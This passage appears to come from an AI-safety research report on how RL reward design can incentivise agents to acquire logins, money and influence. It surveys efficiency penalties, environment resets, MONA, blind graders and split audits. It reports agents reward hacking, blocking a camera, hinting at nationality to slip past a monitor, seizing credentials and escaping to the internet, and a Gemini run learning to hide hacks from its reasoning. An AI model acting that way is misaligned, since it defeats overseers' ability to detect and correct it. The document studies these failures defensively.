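With *n* = 1, for example, a correct answer earns 1 with one call, 0.87 with two and 0.71 with three. A wrong answer earns 0 regardless of the number of calls. When the team added the two parts instead, the model collected reward by making fewer calls without getting the answer right.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 1.01 searches per question, compared with 3.74 for a model trained without the factor. Its accuracy was 36.6%, while the comparison model's was 38.0%.

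*Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) explains why a single reward that combines accuracy with a penalty on calls is hard to tune. A heavy penalty suppresses useful calls, but differences in accuracy outweigh a light one. Suppose each call lowers the reward by 0.01 points, and that two of four attempts fail without making any calls, one succeeds without any, and one succeeds with four. The group formula gives the two successes advantages of +1.04 and +0.96, so the four calls barely matter. If all four attempts succeeded and only the last made calls, it would get −1.73 for the same 0.04-point penalty. But Yan and colleagues trained only on questions the model sometimes got wrong, which makes groups where every attempt succeeds less common.

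One solution is to calculate one advantage for accuracy across all attempts and a separate one for efficiency among the correct attempts. A model trained this way to answer questions about images used tools in about 2% of cases, compared with 98% after standard GRPO, and was also more accurate. On one benchmark of visual detail, accuracy was 88.7% with no weight on efficiency, 91.1% with a weight of 0.15 and 87.4% with 0.20, so a weight that was slightly too high wiped out the gain.

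Other teams vary the penalty with the difficulty of the question. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, give each question 16 attempts, at least 2 of them without tools, and measure its difficulty by the share of attempts that fail. If 15 fail, extra tool calls can reduce the successful attempt's reward by at most a sixteenth. Compared with standard GRPO, their full method reduced calls by 18–25% and raised average performance by 7–10%, though it also changed how training weights individual words. *AdaTIR* (2026) also scales its penalty to difficulty. It reports 44.4% fewer calls and a gain of 6.6 percentage points on AIME 2024, while its reconstruction of Wang and colleagues' method lost accuracy.

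### A benchmark that a shortcut can move

A moving benchmark like Wang and colleagues' would be risky in an environment where agents can acquire access. Suppose three attempts at a task each need three calls, and a fourth takes a login and needs only one metered call. The fourth attempt lowers the benchmark from 3 to 1, so the other three earn 0.71 instead of full reward. Because the method keeps the lowest number from earlier rounds, a single shortcut could keep penalising honest attempts long afterwards.

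*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sets a call allowance for each task before training starts. A judge model examines a stored successful attempt and estimates how many calls the task needs. An extra call uses a third of the allowance on a task that needs three calls, but only a tenth on a task that needs ten. The reward also discounts calls saved by not gathering the evidence. An attempt that gathered the evidence with a login could still earn extra reward for using fewer calls than estimated, but it would not change the estimate used to score other attempts.

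The team tested this on GAIA, a benchmark of long questions that require web searches and other tools. Users of the trained model can set its effort to low or high with a tag in the prompt.

| 9-billion-parameter model | Success rate | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.2% | 8.26 |
| Told its budget in the prompt, without training | 35.4% | 8.50 |
| Trained, low effort | 39.8% | 3.42 |
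| Trained, high effort | 43.8% | 4.44 |

Telling the model about a budget did not alone reduce the number of calls it made, but training did. At low effort, more than half of the reduction came from attempts that would otherwise have run to the 20-call limit. Nearly all such attempts had ended in a wrong answer.

Ye and colleagues also rebuilt Wang and colleagues' method for a 27-billion-parameter model. After 300 training steps, calls had collapsed to 0.01 per attempt. When no attempt in a group makes any calls, the group formula has no difference in calls to use, so it can't correct the model for having cut calls too far. The collapse did not occur at two smaller model sizes.

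### Paying for help in dollars

An agent that can call on stronger models is more relevant to acquired influence, because it decides how much outside capability to use. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao et al., 2025) trained a small model to hand parts of a problem to larger models and other tools. Failed attempts earned 0, and successful ones earned more if they cost less money and took less time, weighted by the user's stated preferences. *ToolOrchestra* calculated the cost from public price lists and varied the prices during training.

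The trained model correctly answered 37.1% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5 with basic tools. Averaged over this test and one other, the trained model cost 9.2 cents per question and GPT-5 cost 30.2 cents. A reward that includes costs can therefore teach a model to buy help selectively. But every helper was on the designers' list and had a price, so the model could not save money by using help it was not supposed to have.

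### Thrift is not restraint

All these training experiments measured some mixture of calls, tokens, money and time. The agents used tools the designers gave them, and no team reports testing whether an agent would take a spare credential or somebody else's account left within reach.

Scoring results per unit of resources used could still reduce acquisition indirectly, because searching for extra access uses resources. A penalty for each call would have made a wide search of the environment less attractive to the OpenAI agent that altered a post's time, at least if the agent had another way to finish the task.

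Most of the rewards above are zero for failure, so dividing the score by resources used leaves the incentive to break in when a task is impossible within the rules. A break-in after a resource-intensive search might score 0.5 instead of 1, but if the other attempts all score 0, the group formula reinforces it as strongly as it would a score of 1.

An experiment on acquisition would also need a comparison run without the penalty for resource use. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), a model's tool use fell from about 0.63 calls per question to about 0.11 during training, although the reward had no explicit penalty for calls. If the reward had included one, researchers might have attributed the whole drop to it.

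A better meter would score actions by what they change. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) does this for shopping agents. An agent can look up products or view the cart three times per turn beyond what the task needs, after which penalties start at 0.1. The first unjustified change to the cart brings a penalty of a full point. A trainer could put using a found login in the most heavily penalized category, but that would be a penalty on acquisition, and someone would have to list the logins.

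### Cost-controlled tests and work worth paying for

Evaluators apply the same idea in *cost-controlled evaluations*, which compare agents at equal cost or report cost and performance together. Su and colleagues plot performance against cost with limits of 10, 20, 50 and 100 turns. *AT-AT* (2026), which rewrites an agent's tools after studying its past attempts, raised the success rate on simulated airline requests from 52.2% to 59.2%, while the cost per conversation rose from 6.2 to 6.8 cents. Only the rise in cost was statistically clear, which a single ratio would have hidden. These evaluations can miss outside resources just as a reward can, so an agent that borrows someone else's account will look efficient.

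Real work often justifies spending more for a better result. In Su and colleagues' plot, every model did better with more turns. *E³-Orch* (2026) trained a model to choose between a weak, cheap helper and a strong, expensive one. During training, the cheap helper's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% on math problems but fell from 55% to 32% on simulated household tasks. So a reward that includes cost can teach an agent to spend more where that helps.

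Cutting calls removes some useful work along with the waste. According to a judge model, 21% of the calls removed by Ye and colleagues' low-effort setting were necessary. On four sets of shorter questions, the 9-billion-parameter model did worse after training at either effort level.

People do not always value lower resource use either. *RideWay* (2026) asked human judges to compare pairs of attempts by agents. When the attempts differed only in their number of tool calls, the votes split evenly between the attempt with fewer calls and the one with more. Extra conversation turns with the user bothered the judges about twice as much as extra calls. An agent trained to minimise calls might therefore skip background checks that nobody minded and ask the customer more questions instead.

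## What changes when everything acquired is taken back at the end of an episode?

Taking everything back at the end of an episode, a measure called the *end-of-episode return*, stops an acquisition from adding to the score in later episodes but not in the current one. In the venue example, the administrator's login no longer brings 5 points in the next episode but still brings 13 in the current one, so training still favours taking it. How much the measure helps depends partly on whether training credits an action with rewards from later episodes, which ordinary methods do not do.

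### Restoring the starting state

The simplest way to take everything back is to discard the whole environment and start the next episode from a saved copy. *DeltaBox* (2026), which describes a system for saving and restoring sandboxes, notes that if only the files are restored, running programs no longer match them. A program the agent started could still hold a login in memory after the file containing it is gone. *SPROUT* (2026), a training system for software agents, avoids this by forbidding background programs, so everything that lasts from one turn to the next is on disk and the system can start a fresh virtual machine from the saved files. Speed is not a serious obstacle, since *DeltaBox* reports restore times of 120 to 700 milliseconds for one common type of virtual machine snapshot.

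*CUA-Sandbox* (2026) saves start-up time by keeping applications running and giving each environment a private store of data. With this design, a reset takes everything back only if all the agent's changes are in the private store.

Outside services are harder to restore. *Belayer* (2026) restores files and running programs after a failure in training, and relies on the sandbox to block changes to anything else. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reverses some outside changes by recording a compensating action for each change an agent makes, then running these actions in reverse order. Before the agent alters a database row, for example, the system saves the old values so that it can put them back. It refuses any request it can't compensate for. The prototype supports only database operations, and the method assumes that nobody else is changing the same data.

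For the venue task, a designer could take back each kind of influence separately:

| Side gain | How the designer takes it back | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator's login | Change the password and end open sessions | Accounts the agent created with it |
| Money from a sponsor | Restore the simulated bank, or reverse the payment | Fees, and whatever the money bought |
| Notes in the agent's memory | Start the next episode with an empty memory | Whatever training has built into the model |
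| Files on a shared service | Delete them, or give each episode a private copy | Copies that other agents made |
| A hotel manager's goodwill | Reset the simulated manager | A real manager's memory |

Changing a password is safer than deleting the agent's copy of it, because the agent may have saved it elsewhere. Taking everything back at the end of an episode also does not stop agents with overlapping episodes from sharing what they acquire, as OpenAI's agents did through their package service.

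### Which episode gets the credit

If the designer takes nothing back, a login from one venue episode can still work in the next. The group formula then credits the 5 extra points to the later episode, not to the one that left the login behind. If one of four later attempts finds the old login and scores 75 while the others score 70, that attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73, and training reinforces finding and using the login. If all four use it, they all score 75, so the policy doesn't change.

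In ordinary training, taking back everything an agent acquired mainly keeps agents from learning to search for what earlier episodes left behind. It matters more when something in the training process selects for results over several episodes.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed how easily a developer can introduce such selection by accident. They call an incentive *hidden* if a behaviour would improve performance but the learner would not learn it more often than chance. Their test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

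| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. The experimenters set the learner to count only the current reward, so it should defect. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour because it means giving up reward now to gain more later.

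The basic learner almost always defected, as intended. The experimenters then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although the reward had not changed. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made cooperation more common.

Krueger and colleagues suggest two reasons why cooperation appeared. Selection over several moves favours learners that invested earlier. Also, a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous move, so it tends to have a higher reward at selection. The second reason would explain why cooperation appeared even when replacement followed every move. Q-learning, another common method, estimates the value of each action. It also learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but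 only from a specially chosen starting point, and otherwise always defected.

A login can create the same dilemma. Suppose the effort of getting it takes 2 points off the score. The login does nothing for the current booking, but it adds 5 points to the next one and then expires. Within any group of attempts, taking the login lowers the score by 2, so ordinary training discourages it. But a policy that always takes the login averages 73 after the first episode, compared with 70 for one that never does. A developer who ran several training runs and kept the one with the best final score would favour the policy that takes logins. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, notes that this kind of selection between runs may exert much weaker pressure than the training updates.

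Krueger and colleagues used *context swapping* as a remedy, moving each learner to a different copy of the environment so that another learner inherits its investments. This reduced cooperation to near the level seen without population-based training, though cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners. Swapping did not help in a simulated news service, where population-based training made recommenders change users' interests faster. Restoring the starting state is more thorough than swapping because no learner inherits anything. Both remedies fail if the copies of the environment can influence one another.

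### Training that rewards preparation

Some newer methods deliberately credit an episode with later rewards. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trains an agent on a series of episodes so that it explores early and uses what it learned later. In simplified form, the credit for an episode is

credit = own reward + γ × next episode's reward + γ² × the reward after that + ...

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later episodes count. At γ = 0 this is ordinary training. At γ = 0.9, the login's 5 later points add 4.5 to the credit for taking it, which raises its advantage over a plain booking from 13 points to 17.5. *MAGE* (2026) uses a similar sum, with separate discounts for steps within an episode and for later episodes.

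Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, argue that training on isolated tasks poorly suits agents that will work in one place for a long time. They credit each episode with the average reward of the current and later tasks. In one of their games, an agent crosses a frozen lake using four buttons, and each new environment assigns the buttons to directions at random. The agent can write a short note for itself between tasks. During training, the average reward on the first task of a series rose from 0.18 to 0.45, and on the fourth task from 0.28 to 0.76.

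This agent learned to collect and pass on useful information, as a good employee would. The same training would also reward an agent for writing a password in its note. A designer could avoid this by letting the notes persist but changing every credential between tasks. The designer would also need to check that the notes don't provide access in some other way, such as through the address of an account the agent has opened.

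### An agent in a closed room

If an agent's score is final before anything outside the environment can affect it, power outside the environment cannot raise the score. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents a design for a very capable agent based on this idea.

The agent runs on a disconnected computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends at once and every remaining step earns 0. The argument has four steps:

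1. The agent chooses actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then, all the rewards for that episode are fixed.
4. Gaining power outside the room therefore cannot increase the reward that the agent is maximising.

The argument does not cover power inside the room. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still benefits from convincing the operator that a wrong answer is right. In the venue task, the login has its effect before the score is fixed, so it corresponds to power inside the room.

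The room must also let no information out, and nobody may tamper with the computer. Outside power must be useless to the agent, and the agent must also believe that it is. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a follow-up, repeats this condition. An agent could learn to predict its rewards perfectly and still suspect that its true reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, not the number the operator typed. It might then try to trick the operator into starting something outside the room that would later change the stored number.

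Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that considers a huge set of possible theories of the world, which they assume includes the true one, and gives less initial weight to theories that need more memory to predict what happens during an episode. They also assume that any sufficiently accurate theory in which outside events affect the reward needs more memory than the true theory. If so, a strong enough penalty on memory makes it very likely that the agent eventually settles on theories that give it no reason to seek outside power. This guarantee applies only in the long run, and the agent is impractical to build because it would have to simulate the entire world. The evidence for the memory assumption is also thin, consisting mainly of a finding that successful agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments.

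A language model trained by reinforcement learning does not choose between theories in this way, so the proof does not carry over to it. The design still suggests that each score should be final before the agent's actions can have outside effects. Carlsmith warns that if designers go back and edit the rewards of earlier episodes, a model might learn to care whether anyone ever changes its recorded score, which would give it a reason to seek lasting power. If a designer needs time to check for cheating, it is safer to delay the score until the checks are complete. The episode then effectively lasts until the checks end, so the agent's access should be revoked before they begin.

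### Longer episodes

The return prevents fewer gains when an episode covers more work. Suppose a login takes so much effort to get that it costs the agent 30 points, but it then adds 12 points to every booking. If an episode contains one booking, taking the login loses 18 points. If it contains *n* bookings, the change in the total score is

12*n* − 30

which is positive from the third booking onwards. An agent trained on single bookings would learn to leave this login alone, while one trained on a month of bookings would learn to take it on the first day. The return would follow at the end of the month, when the login had already paid for itself.

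Carlsmith makes the same point about seizing power. If a model cares only about reward in its current episode, and seizing power would take at least six months, the model has no reason to try in a shorter episode. This argument weakens as episodes get longer, and developers want agents that can handle long projects.

Developers can also easily misjudge how long an episode is. Carlsmith distinguishes the *intuitive episode*, the unit developers call an episode, from the *incentivized episode*, the period over which training pushes the model to optimize results. A developer might call each booking an episode, but if training rewards actions in one booking for the results of later ones, the incentivized episode is longer. It cannot outlast the training run, because no update can respond to events after the run ends.

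A designer can divide a long project into short episodes and take back any unapproved access between them. The agent would then have to repeat the 30-point effort for each booking, so getting the login would no longer raise its reward. But the designer has to decide what should carry over at each break. For instance, a half-finished booking must be kept, along with the permissions the agent legitimately needs to finish it.

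### What nobody can take back

Information is the hardest gain to remove, because the training update can preserve it. If an agent finds a password and earns a high reward, training makes the model more likely to produce the text of that episode, which may include the password. Restoring the sandbox does not undo this change to the model. If every episode starts from the same saved copy, the password is also in the same place each time. Designers should therefore generate new credentials for each episode and vary where they put them.

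Goodwill and favours owed are harder to take back when real people are involved. A simulated hotel manager forgets the agent after a reset, but a real manager may remember a pleasant exchange and offer a discount months later. The designer could write to the manager and decline any future favours, but that would not erase the good impression. Even if a sponsor's payment can be returned, it may already have paid for a better room.

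*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) holds back actions that nobody can undo until the work they belong to is final. A training environment could hold an outgoing email until the episode ended and then delete it. However, an agent cannot negotiate a booking if nobody replies, so most environments will need simulated people to answer it.

Taking everything back also doesn't remove the habit of acquiring things. In July, OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials and cleared their message board, but agents soon found new ways onto the internet.

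### Goals that outlast the episode

A model may come to care about what happens after an episode even if training never rewards that concern. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has produced some people who plan for the next trillion years, although natural selection has operated for only a few billion. Suppose a model earns reward for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. That training may be compatible with both the goal "get coins in these ten minutes" and the goal "get coins over all time".

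Carlsmith suggests that goals may have no time limit by default. A model with five minutes to solve a math problem might still care whether somebody solves it afterwards. A model may also measure time in steps or words during training, and it is unclear how such a limit would translate into days or months in real work.

Training penalises a long-term goal whenever pursuing it lowers the current reward. For example, a model given five minutes to solve a maths problem fails if it spends them writing an appeal for future mathematicians to solve it. Designers can create such cases by offering the model a chance to give up coins now for more coins later, and training it not to accept. Carlsmith thinks this can work well on a model that doesn't yet understand that it is in training. After that point, a model with long-term goals might hide them by turning down the offer.

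Taking back everything at the end of an episode makes this kind of correction less likely to happen by chance. If the agent knows that every login will stop working when the episode ends, it has no reason to spend effort on one for later use, whatever its long-term goals, so training never includes the choice that would reveal those goals. The designer could include some episodes in which the agent has good reason to believe that a login will keep working, but loses a few points in the current episode by taking it. Krueger and colleagues' basic learner faced a choice like this and learned not to invest. The next episode should still start from a clean state, so that no agent earns reward for using what an earlier one left.

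### Practising an orderly handover

Agents in real use often keep their memory and accounts from one task to the next. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can cause problems: a stored login can keep working long after the user meant it to lapse, and an old summary can override newer evidence. An agent that starts every training episode afresh never faces these problems, so it gets no practice in closing accounts, giving up permissions it no longer needs or keeping track of promises. It may even learn that it can skip the cleanup because someone else always does it.

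One remedy is to score a handover before the automatic return. The agent would list the accounts it opened, the access it holds, the payments still due and the promises it made. It would then close what nobody needs and pass the rest to a named person. Ding and colleagues propose a similar pilot evaluation, which scores how an agent changes and repairs stored information as well as the quality of its answers. A training grader could check the agent's list against the environment's records.

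If the grader gave points for each login the agent returned, the agent could raise its score by taking logins just to return them. The grader should instead deduct points for anything the agent leaves open or fails to report, so that an agent that took nothing and left nothing unfinished gets full marks.

A good handover does not cancel what the agent gained by using the login, so the designer may also want to charge for taking it. But a charge that applied only to reported logins would teach the agent to keep quiet. Suppose the charge is 15 points, the records reveal a hidden login in a share *d* of cases, and a hidden login that comes to light costs an extra *h* points. Reporting costs 15 points, while hiding costs *d*(15 + *h*) on average. Reporting is better for the agent when

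*h* > 15(1 − *d*) ÷ *d*

An extra deduction of 2 points is enough if the records reveal 90% of hidden logins, but it has to be more than 15 points if they reveal only half.

Checking the handover against a fixed list when the episode ends keeps an agent from earning reward for access that its successor uses later. An employer cares about how well the next agent does with the handover, but grading on that would credit one episode with the reward of another, and an agent could then earn points by leaving its successor a working password.

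## What does it achieve to hide side gains from the grader?

Hiding side gains from the grader keeps it from awarding points for them, but the agent can still earn points by using them. In the venue example, hiding them removes the 3 points for initiative, but the agent can still use the administrator's login to get a better booking, which raises its score from 70 to 80. Two other methods go further by leaving some effects of an action out of its reward.

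### What a blind grader receives

A *blind grader* assesses the agent's work without information about what the agent gained while producing it. For the venue task, the designer would give the grader the event brief and the booking, with its room, date, price and terms, but withhold the record of the agent's actions, account balances and contacts. Many programming graders are already blind in this sense, because they are automatic tests that run the finished code without any record of how the agent produced it.

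The submitted work can still reveal a side gain to the grader. If an agent booking a hotel room can attach a covering note, it can mention its excellent contact at the hotel, and training will reinforce such notes if the grader scores them higher. A fixed form with fields for the room, date and price gives the agent less opportunity to do this.

Hiding side gains from the grader takes little effort, but there is little evidence that it solves a common problem, since neither OpenAI nor the ROME team reported a case of a grader giving credit for such gains.

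### Which effects count towards the reward

A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of what affects what in an environment. It shows the agent's decisions, the reward and the things in between, with an arrow wherever one item directly affects another. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, used these diagrams to study when an agent has a reason to tamper with its own reward. For the login, the diagram contains two chains:

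take the login → hold the login → better booking → reward

take the login → hold the login → impressed grader → reward

An agent can have an incentive to control something only if, in a causal diagram, a chain of arrows leads from its decision through that thing to the reward. Hiding the login from the grader removes the arrow from "hold the login" to "impressed grader". But the other chain from the decision to the reward still passes through the login, so the incentive remains.

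A *path-specific objective* deals with both chains at once by calculating the reward as if the agent's decision had no effect on whether it holds the login. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed the method for what they call *delicate* parts of an environment, where it is hard to specify what the designer wants and easy to cause harm by deliberate manipulation. A person's political beliefs might be one example. The reward for an action becomes

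the total reward it would bring if the delicate part stayed as it would have been under a default action

In the simplest test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path brings a reward of 1, and a short path would bring 10, but a person is standing on the short one, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. With a path-specific objective, the program evaluates every action as if the person stayed on the path. Pushing the person has no benefit in that evaluation, so the agent takes the long path and collects 1. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent uses the short path.

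### The venue without the login

In the venue task, the method scores the decision to take the login in a copy of the environment where the login never arrives. There, the agent loses 2 points for the effort, makes the plain booking and gets 68, so training favours leaving the login alone.

This is harder to calculate when the agent has gained information. Suppose the agent uses the login to read the real calendar, then asks for the one good room that is free. If the designer replays that request in the copy, the agent still gets the better booking. The designer has to go back to just before the agent got the login, refuse the login, and let the agent continue, which takes an extra run. Farquhar and colleagues note that measuring path-specific effects over more than one step requires assumptions as well as experiments, although such assumptions can be reasonable in a simulator.

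The designer also needs a default for the delicate part. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating what a trusted policy would have done, writing a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or freezing it at its current value. Freezing suits a login, since permissions rarely change by themselves. A hotel manager's goodwill changes during any conversation, so it needs one of the other two methods.

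A path-specific objective removes the incentive to acquire something but does not penalise having it. If the login sits in an email the agent had to read anyway, saving it neither raises nor lowers the reward. The agent may also acquire influence as a side effect of good work. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulated news service, where they treated users' preferences as delicate. Their objective slowed the drift in those preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and it added less than 15% to training time. But the preferences still drifted, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they were shown. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Similarly, a polite agent will gain some goodwill whether or not it has an incentive to.

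### Paying for each step on a forecast

A designer may not know in advance which parts of an environment an agent could exploit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that needs no such list. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. "Myopic" means short-sighted, and approval comes from an *overseer*, a person or program that judges each step. The two kinds of training differ in what counts towards a step's credit:

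ordinary training: credit = the step's own reward + later rewards

MONA: credit = the step's own reward + the overseer's approval

The overseer approves each step based on how much they expect it to help with the rest of the task, without seeing what it led to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that look useful to the overseer. If the overseer does not foresee a scheme's payoff, the steps that set it up get no extra approval for it.

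Unlike a blind grader, which sees only the result, MONA's overseer judges the method without seeing the result.

Suppose the agent takes the login in one step and makes the booking in the next. Ordinary training gives the first step −2 + 12, or 10 points. MONA gives it −2 plus the overseer's approval. If the overseer thinks the login doesn't belong in the task and gives no approval, the step scores −2 and training discourages it. But an overseer who expects the login to help, and sees nothing wrong with taking it, might add 12 points and restore the full incentive. MONA therefore protects best against plans whose separate steps look pointless or whose purpose the overseer cannot guess, while its protection against an obvious theft depends on the overseer's standards.

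The group formula from the first section gives every action in an episode the same advantage, so a designer who wanted to use MONA would need a separate reward for each step.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both. Two of the environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 language model from Google.

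In the first experiment, an agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, then poor code that passed them. It got a high training reward but did badly on better tests that the experimenters had withheld. The MONA agent got less reward in training but wrote better code.

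In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The experimenters built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with more doubt. The monitor rarely flagged this. When the experimenters changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not change. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

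The third was a small grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. An ordinary agent blocked the camera with one box, then pushed both into the hole for reward. With MONA, the agent pushed in only one box, as intended. The experimenters also tried intermediate settings, in which training also counted the next few rewards. Counting rewards further ahead made the agent more likely to block the camera, but it also helped the agent finish the task when the overseer's forecasts were poor.

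These environments are small and contain no money or credentials, but they show that training can stop reinforcing a scheme the overseer never notices, which no penalty for detected misconduct can do.

### Forecasts, outcomes and the cost in performance

The protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model read the rewritten application and make a decision, then based approval of the rewrite on that decision. The agent again learned to hint at nationality through its tone, and the fixed copy responded to the hints. A blind grader could respond to hints in the same way if it is a fixed model that reads the agent's free text, because removing the word "administrator" from a report may not remove every sign of the login.

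The problem can also return if the overseer consults a better forecaster, such as a prediction market where traders bet on how well the agent will do. Traders who spotted the hidden nationality would bet on a high score, and the overseer would then reward the trick without knowing about it.

MONA rules out some good strategies along with the bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues mention move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would hardly have approved it in advance. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming test, for example, an agent could write code that lists the expected answers. Step size therefore matters a great deal for an agent with a command line, because one short script can find a login and use it.

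In January 2025 the MONA team thought its method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. It made an exception for cases where a developer cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures and does not trust the monitor to catch them all. Since the attack on Hugging Face, that exception has covered more training.

The main practical question is who could supply millions of forecasts. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested learned overseers in the camera environment. Results released with the original work gave these figures for a neural network agent, to which Heath added the best of several short runs:

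| Training | Blocked the camera | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact forecasts | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The learned overseer consisted of two classifiers, one predicting proper behaviour and the other predicting cheating, and the reward was the difference between them. The cheating rate under this overseer was zero, but that is weak evidence of safety because the agent usually failed to do anything useful. Heath's runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might raise the rate of either cheating or useful behaviour.

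### A grader that cannot see cannot punish

Blinding helps only if a grader that saw the login would have rewarded it. A stricter grader that took off 15 points for using somebody else's access would lower the score with the login to 65, and training would favour the plain booking. Blinding that grader would raise the score to 80, and training would favour using the login instead. OpenAI's copied software library shows the same weakness, since a stolen program can pass every test of quality.

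An agent's beliefs about the grader can also change its behaviour. *why do models task game* (2026) found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's choice to exploit loopholes in its tasks depended partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability. An agent that learns its grader never looks at methods may therefore use methods it would otherwise avoid. By contrast, the agents in OpenAI's July evaluation spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist.

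### What a visible penalty taught a Gemini model

Punishing what a grader can see also risks teaching the agent to hide it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were a form of *reward hacking*, or scoring well in a way the designer did not intend. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

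*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the training run, the model's use of words associated with hacking fell by 61%, while features of its solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks increased from about 11 to about 46 for every 100 hacks at the start. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

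Such a penalty can backfire under the group formula. Suppose two of four attempts make the plain booking and score 70. The other two take the login and score 80 before any penalty, but one mentions this in its reasoning and loses 20 points. The scores are then 70, 70, 60 and 80. The unpenalized attempt that took the login gets the only positive advantage, +1.41, so training reinforces taking the login without mentioning it.

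This experience concerned reasoning text rather than assets. A model can easily omit a sentence from its reasoning and still take the shortcut. But an agent that takes a login usually leaves traces in the booking system's records, and it cannot remove them by omitting them from its reasoning. A penalty based on those records gives the agent a reason not to take the login, but also a reason to look for access that the system does not record.

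Other experiments suggest that the pressure must be fairly strong to cause concealment, and that concealment can have other causes. *CoT Monitoring*, published by OpenAI in 2025, reports that penalising misbehaviour found in the written reasoning made agents more capable and better behaved when training pushed only lightly against the monitor. With heavier pressure, agents hid their intentions and went on cheating. In the loan experiment, the MONA team once reversed the monitor's penalty by mistake, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary agent still didn't mention nationality and conveyed it through tone instead. The team thinks the model was already disinclined to bring it up.

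Hiding the agent's reasoning from the grader may not fully protect that reasoning either. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* tests whether penalizing a word in a model's answers also makes the word rarer in its reasoning, and warns that it can. So if a grader marks down finished work that mentions a side gain, the agent may also stop mentioning the gain in its reasoning.

### Separate judges for the work and the conduct

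A designer can keep the benefits of blinding and still penalise misconduct by splitting the judgment in two. A blind grader scores the quality of the booking. A separate audit receives the environment's records and the list of what the agent was allowed to use, and checks whether the agent stayed within it. A fixed rule then combines the results. If the grader gives the booking 80 points and the audit deducts 15 for the login, the attempt scores 65. Like any acquisition charge, this deduction must be the right size and based on reliable measurement.

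The auditor should not see the quality score. A single grader that saw both the room and the login might overlook the login because the room was so good, or give the agent credit for initiative. Separate judges prevent a side gain from directly raising the quality score, and prevent an impressive result from making the auditor more lenient about how the agent got it.

Some designers might prefer to discard episodes that fail the audit, so that training never pushes directly against it. This weakens the deterrent considerably. Suppose one attempt in a group of four takes the login, the others all score alike, and the audit catches the login in a share *d* of cases. An undetected login gets an advantage of +1.73. If the designer discards the episodes that the audit catches, the average is

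1.73 × (1 − *d*)

which is positive unless the audit catches everything. A deduction, like any other acquisition charge, discourages the login once the audit catches it more than half the time. With 90% detection, the average is about +0.17 if the designer discards the episodes, and −1.39 if a deduction puts them below the others. Discarding only slows the learning of a bad habit, while the deduction can reverse it.

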